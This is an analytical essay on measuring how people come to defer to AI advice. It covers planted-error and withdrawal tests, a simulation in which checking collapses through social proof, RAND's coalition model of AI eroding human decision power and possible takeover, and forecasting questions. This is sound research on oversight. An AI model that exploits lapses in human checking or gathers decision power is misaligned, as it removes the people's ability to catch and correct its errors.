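When a tool is withdrawn permanently, people can't wait for it to return, as they can during an outage. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is better evidence of lost skill than a slowdown during an outage, although the study concerns older software and one group of workers.

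### Costs and objections

Tests can make people more alert. People tend to miss rare things, and airports use projected threats partly to counter this by making threats more common. If an AI makes a mistake in 1% of cases and an evaluator plants errors in another 3%, reviewers will see errors about four times as often. They may then check more carefully and catch more of the real ones, which is good for safety but makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be without the test. Keeping the planting rate constant makes results comparable from year to year. Planting errors very rarely gives a more realistic catch rate, but results take longer.

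Planting errors is riskier in live medical care, because a doctor who misses one might act on it. A hospital could, like the airports, reveal each planted error as soon as the doctor responds, before anyone treats the patient. It could also use old scans from patients whose diagnosis is already certain. Either method takes up doctors' time, and frequent planted errors may lead them to distrust an AI that is usually right.

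Withdrawing AI can also harm patients if the AI works. The Polish trial could include colonoscopies without AI because routine care already included both kinds. That justification weakens as evidence of AI's benefit grows. Tests on recorded cases avoid the risk, but doctors may try harder when they know they are being tested. Turning AI off on a few randomly chosen days would give more realistic results, but would be acceptable only if the expected harm to patients was small.

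A more basic objection is that losing an unneeded skill is harmless. Scientific American cites satellite navigation as a technology that has eroded an older skill, and many drivers would consider that a good trade. The same could be true in medicine. If AI raised adenoma detection by 8 points when it was on, and lost skill lowered detection by 6 points when the AI was off, patients would be better off on average unless the AI was off more than 57% of the time.

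This calculation assumes that doctors need the skill only when the AI is unavailable, but they may also need it to notice when the AI is wrong. In a trial by Anthropic that Scientific American describes, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with AI scored 50% and the others 67%, and the AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in the code. Engineers who have to approve such code need that skill even if they never have to write the code themselves.

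## Which indicators move first, and how reliable each is

Planted-error tests come closer to measuring deference than usage figures do, but they are expensive and few organisations have run one twice. A cheaper measure that reliably changed before the test results did would give an organisation time to act. There is no published evidence of such a measure for the AI systems now in use. The evidence on timing comes from older court records, a few small studies with repeated measurements, and theoretical models.

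### What it takes to show a lead

To show that one measure leads another, a researcher needs four things:

- a defined outcome, such as the share of wrong AI advice that people accept in ordinary work
- repeated readings of both the measure and the outcome, for comparable people and cases
- a lag of roughly the same length each time the outcome changes
- a reason to expect that order

Suppose a hospital's doctors check less in spring and accept more wrong advice in autumn. This could be a coincidence. If the same six-month gap appeared in five hospitals that had introduced the tool in different years, coincidence would be a poor explanation. With quarterly readings, a researcher could also estimate this equation:

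overreliance next quarter = *a* + *b* × overreliance now + *c* × checking now

If *c* is clearly negative, less checking now predicts more overreliance next quarter, beyond what current overreliance already predicts. The researcher should also test whether overreliance predicts less checking later, since people who get used to accepting bad advice may then check less. Even if checking consistently falls before overreliance rises, the first change may not cause the second. A new model might make people check less immediately and also produce subtler errors that they end up accepting months later.

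No pair of measures for current AI systems meets all four conditions. Anthropic has published only one planted-error test of people approving an agent's commands, and one result can't show whether changes in its usage figures come before changes in test performance. Its data on auto-approval and interruptions compare users with different amounts of experience rather than tracking the same users over time. Pollsters repeat questions about trust but don't measure whether the same respondents accept wrong advice. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), studies that follow people over repeated sessions track whether they rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason without it.

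Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed participants at a German university three times over six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. Daily AI use rose from 52% of participants to 96%, while their confidence that they could prove their answers to harder problems declined. But the rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between them. They ran no significance tests, and the drop in confidence doesn't show that people checked answers less often.

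Reported trust also depends on how long people have used a product. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49% of students reported more trust in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, just after using it, and 17% reported less. After extended use, 39% reported more trust and 37% less. Average trust could therefore rise when many people are trying AI for the first time and level off later, regardless of how deference changes.

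Older risk tools provide better evidence of which indicators move first. In Kentucky, judges departed from the tool's recommendations less often after the 2011 bail law. In Virginia, the gap between similar offenders on either side of the risk tool's cut-off shrank before the share diverted from jail or prison fell, so the gap would have warned earlier that reliance was weakening. Each sequence happened only once, in a single state using a simple checklist.

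### Does checking fall before anything else?

Deference plausibly appears in private habits before it reaches official rules. People can stop checking AI output without permission, so checking should fall first. People who check less find fewer reasons to disagree, so overrides should fall next. Skills fade later, after a long period without practice. Institutions rewrite their rules once the new habits seem normal, though every step in this sequence has exceptions.

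The argument assumes that people check a system less as they come to trust it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that checking a chatbot is a routine largely separate from trust, since users can quickly look up a fact or ask again whatever they think of the system. If so, checking may hold steady while trust rises. Checking can also change form. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, so counting only approvals would exaggerate the decline in checking.

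When people check an AI's advice less, their override rate can rise or fall, depending on whether accepting or overriding the advice takes less effort. Alert fatigue, for example, raises it. Overrides could also fall before checking does if the AI improves, because people would have less to object to but might relax their checking only after a long run of good advice.

The Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot did worse in an exam straight afterwards, while the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss of skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites a study by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to engage with AI feedback. Weak skills can also come first, because someone who never learned to judge an answer has little ability to check it. A slow decline might also speed up.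 MIT describes an economic model in which very accurate AI discourages individual learning and so erodes shared knowledge, with a possible tipping point.

Formal rules are sometimes the last indicator to change. Many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic made automated checking the default. Anthropic defended the change partly with its planted-error test, in which the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people caught. But in Kentucky the rule came first. Claude Code's new default will also affect how much its users check.

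Where people choose how to use an AI tool, a drop in how often they check its output seems to be the best candidate for an early warning, though the data cannot yet confirm this. Where a legislature, employer or software company sets the default, that rule will probably change before checking declines.

### A simulation in which checking collapses

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates how a group could stop checking even though its AI gets no better or worse. The standard version has 400 simulated people, who face a task at each of 100 steps. They can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify the answer. They choose by comparing three values:

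- solving alone is worth the person's chance of success, minus the effort
- accepting is worth the score the person expects from the AI, minus a cost of using it
- verifying is worth the expected score after any corrections, minus the costs of using the AI and of checking

Checking reduces an option's value, and the reduction is larger for harder tasks. By default, it is 0.2 times the difficulty. If a right answer is worth 1, checking a task of difficulty 0.75 subtracts 0.15. People usually pick the most valuable option but sometimes pick another. The probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to ten times its value.

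People learn how good the AI is from experience. Verifying an answer shows them how good it is, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker, over-optimistic signal. In one version, they also learn from their neighbours' results. Learning from neighbours made people's trust more alike but hardly changed overall overreliance, which was 0.30 to 0.31 in all four network arrangements.

Checking collapsed only when Biswas added social proof, meaning that people find it more attractive to accept answers unchecked when they see their neighbours doing so:

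value of accepting = original value + *s* × share of neighbours who accepted unchecked last time

Suppose accepting and verifying start out equally attractive, *s* is 0.3, and nobody solves tasks alone. Half the neighbours accepted last time, which adds 0.15 to the value of accepting and raises the share who accept to 82%. That larger share adds about 0.25 at the next step, and 92% accept. In the full simulation, verifying fell from 29% of choices to 0.2% when *s* was raised from 0 to 0.6.

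Biswas's overreliance score rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The score is an average over all tasks, in which an answer accepted unchecked counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0.5 if it is partly right, and everything else counts as 0, so it is not the share of wrong advice accepted.

Biswas also tested remedies in a group with a poor AI, hard tasks and *s* at 0.3, where only 4% of choices were to verify. Reducing the effort of checking by three quarters raised this to 12%, weakening the social pull by 40% raised it to 17%, and making other people's checking visible raised it to 100%. Biswas concludes that what people see others doing matters more than how easy checking is. However, the pull of visible checking was set at 1.0, more than three times the pull of visible acceptance, and weaker settings produced only a partial recovery. The ranking of remedies therefore depends partly on how strong Biswas made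 each one.

The collapse depends on social proof, and Biswas has not estimated how strong social proof is in real workplaces. He also keeps the AI's quality and the network fixed, but if the AI improved, some of the fall in checking would be sensible. A simplified version of the equations allows a sudden tipping point, but in the full simulation checking declined smoothly as social proof grew stronger. Biswas therefore expects real checking to erode gradually, which would be harder to notice than a sudden drop.

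In the simulation, someone who accepts a wrong answer instead of verifying it lowers the checking rate and raises overreliance at the same step, so the simulation can't show that checking falls first. Neighbours' behaviour does come earlier, because it affects people's choices one step later. An employer could ask staff how often they see colleagues check AI output, which might be an inexpensive leading indicator, but nobody knows how long one step of the simulation would last in an office.

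### RAND's model of who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, studies groups that make decisions together. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of turning individual preferences into group decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle an outcome whatever the others want. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) calls a member who is decisive alone a dictator.

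Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways people can lose power: a group can remove them from its decisions, give AI systems decision-making power, or let AI control which options they see.

In a five-member committee that approves proposals by majority vote, any three members can pass a proposal, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows how different changes would affect them.

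| Committee | Minimal coalitions that can pass a proposal | Members in each | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two seats are cut | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two AIs | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people and three AIs | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Five people voting on an AI's shortlist | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Replacing two people with AIs leaves the number and size of the coalitions unchanged, but only one coalition can now act without an AI. With a third AI, the AIs can pass proposals without any people. In the last row, the AI has no vote, but a proposal needs a place on the AI's shortlist as well as three votes. A researcher who counted only votes would miss the shortlist requirement and record ten coalitions of three people.

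The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Taken literally, this description also fits a committee of five people who must all agree, since only the whole committee can pass anything. The number of coalitions is therefore alarming only in combination with who belongs to them.

The metrics describe formal power, which can stay the same while deference grows. If three of the five people always voted as a chatbot advised, the table would still show ten all-human coalitions. The closest published data may be Anthropic's estimates for the actions of agents built on its API. An estimated 73% of those actions appeared to have a person in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible, but these figures do not show whether the person used any judgment.

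In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs: how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. Decision time is easy to log and could shrink before override rates change, for example if a hospital doubled the number of AI-read scans each radiologist must sign. But people also decide faster when cases are easier, so the hospital would need to compare similar cases. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

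### The indicators compared

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers measures of AI's influence across society. Any such collection needs notes on what conclusions each measure can support. The table below gives timing relative to a rise in the share of wrong AI advice that people accept. The entries on timing, stability and independence are judgments.

| Indicator | What it measures | Likely timing | Coverage | Stability when products change | Independence of publisher | Main rival explanation |
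|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust surveys | Stated trust | Unclear | Whole countries | Medium | Mostly high | More people new to AI |
| Adoption surveys | Use | Early, but says little about deference | Firms and workers nationwide | Medium | High for official surveys | New question wording |
| Clicks on cited sources | Part of checking | Early | Volunteers and browsing panels | Low | High for outside studies | Page layout |
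| Ratings of chatbot conversations | Signs of deference | Coincident | One company's users | Low | Low | Changes in who is sampled |
| Automated share of chats | Delegation | Early | One company's users | Low | Low | New classifier or mix of tasks |
| Agent approvals and interruptions | Delegation and supervision | Early | Mostly programmers | Very low | Low | New default settings |
| Medical override rates | Reliance | Coincident | Single hospitals | Low | Mixed | Better or worse advice |
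| Court departure rates | Reliance | Coincident | Single states or countries | High, as tools rarely change | High | Rules on departing |
| Invented legal citations | Unchecked reliance | Late | Many countries, best in the US | Low | Fairly high | Better models |
| Repeated advice experiments | Reliance after a first opinion | Coincident | Small, mostly lay samples | High if the advice is fixed | High | Different participants |
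| Planted-error tests | Errors caught | Coincident | Small groups | High if difficulty is matched | Depends on who runs them | Errors that are harder or familiar |
| Withdrawal tests | Unaided performance | Late | Small groups | Medium | High | Low effort or heavy workload |
| Coalition metrics | Formal power | Late, unless a rule changes first | No series yet | High | High | Rules that differ from practice |

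The measures with the widest coverage tend to be the least informative about deference. Most of the indicators marked early are also unstable, because companies keep redesigning the products whose logs record small changes in behaviour. An early signal from one of these logs is a good reason to run a planted-error test, but it is weak evidence on its own.

### Forecasting with the indicators

Forecasting an indicator tests how well we understand it. The share of Claude chats in which users simply handed over a task rose from 27% to 39% in the roughly seven months to August 2025. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about 44% for November, but Anthropic reported 32%.

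The Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with ways of finding the questions from whose answers experts would learn most about AI risk. Traders on the prediction market Manifold have put the chance at 34% for one of the resulting questions, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* Administrative disempowerment is a broad concept that needs a lot of defining. These two sample questions are narrower.

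| | Plans rejected | AI that only assists |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will Claude Code users reject fewer than 30% of the plans submitted for their approval? | Will fewer than 60% of US firms that use AI say it only helps with tasks workers still perform? |
| Source | Anthropic's published figures | The AI supplement to the Census Bureau's business survey |
| Latest reading | 39%, published August 2026 | 66%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
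| Closing date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| Resolves yes | If the last figure published by then, covering any part of 2027, is below 30% | If the first supplement collected after 2026 and published by then gives a figure below 60% |
| Resolves no | If that figure is 30% or more | If that figure is 60% or more |
| Void | If there is no such figure, or Anthropic has changed when Claude submits plans | If there is no such figure, or the bureau has changed the answer options |

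A new default could distort the answer to the question about plans, just as one distorted the approval rate for commands. If Anthropic let Claude skip approval for the simplest plans, and users seldom reject those, the rejection rate would rise without anyone becoming more careful. The void rule covers this case only if Anthropic announces the change.

The Census question could be misleading if the mix of firms answering it changes. Suppose 173 of every 1,000 firms use AI and 66% of those say it only assists workers. If 73 more firms adopt AI and 85% of them say the same, the overall share rises to 72%, even though no existing user has changed its practice. It would be better to count only firms that already used AI in the earlier supplement, if the bureau published that figure. The bureau's switch from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" could also change which firms count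 themselves as users. The rule above does not void the question over this wording change, so a forecaster would have to allow for it.

A result should change a forecaster's estimate less when other causes could easily have produced it. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that Claude Code users are becoming less careful. A rejection rate below 30% might have a 50% chance of appearing if they are, and a 25% chance if they are not, since Claude's plans may have improved. That result should raise the estimate to 46%. A clear drop on a planted-error test with errors of fixed difficulty might have a 60% chance of appearing if users are becoming less careful, and a 10% chance otherwise. That result should raise the estimate from 30% to 72%. Forecasters could state their own probabilities before the results come in.

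### A better panel

To find out which indicators move first, researchers would need to follow the same people for several years. Anthropic (2026) showed that part of this is feasible when it linked survey answers to usage records for about 9,700 Claude users. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and found that the people whose use was most automated were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their work. But the survey covered only one company's customers, left out infrequent users, and did not test whether anyone caught errors.

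An independent panel could consist of 1,000 people recruited from a random sample of the population, including users of several companies' products. With members' permission, software would record which AI answers they saw, which sources they opened and which model version replied. Each quarter, members would also complete tasks with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong.

On a random tenth of the tasks, panel members would give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking a model because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Being asked for a first opinion might teach panel members the same habit, so the researchers should randomly assign some members to a control group that is never asked for one, and compare the two groups over time.

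The tasks should include advice from current models, to show how people respond to today's products, and advice saved from the first year, to show whether the people themselves have changed. The saved advice should come with new questions of matched difficulty to prevent memorising. The researchers could also give half the members each new model a month later than the rest, so that an immediate effect of the model would appear in one group before the other.

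If each member received three planted errors a quarter and people caught about half of them, the catch rate would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, allowing for some similarity between one person's results. Researchers could then detect a fall of 5 points from one quarter to the next. They should tell members about each planted error as soon as they answer, so that nobody leaves with false information.

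The panel could also test whether trust changes before behaviour does. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) provides a questionnaire, developed with surveys in China and the United States, that separates emotional trust, trust in the AI's competence, belief in its good intentions and integrity, and perceived risk. If trust in the AI's competence repeatedly rose in the quarter before checking fell, it would be a useful leading indicator even if the others were not.

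Recruitment would be difficult. In *The Decision to Verify*, most people left the study after the introduction because they had to install a browser extension. People who accept that much monitoring may be unusually trusting or unusually interested in AI. The researchers could offer people who refuse the extension a short version without it, then compare how often each group accepts planted errors. They should also replace members who drop out and report results separately for the original members, so that newcomers do not create a false trend.
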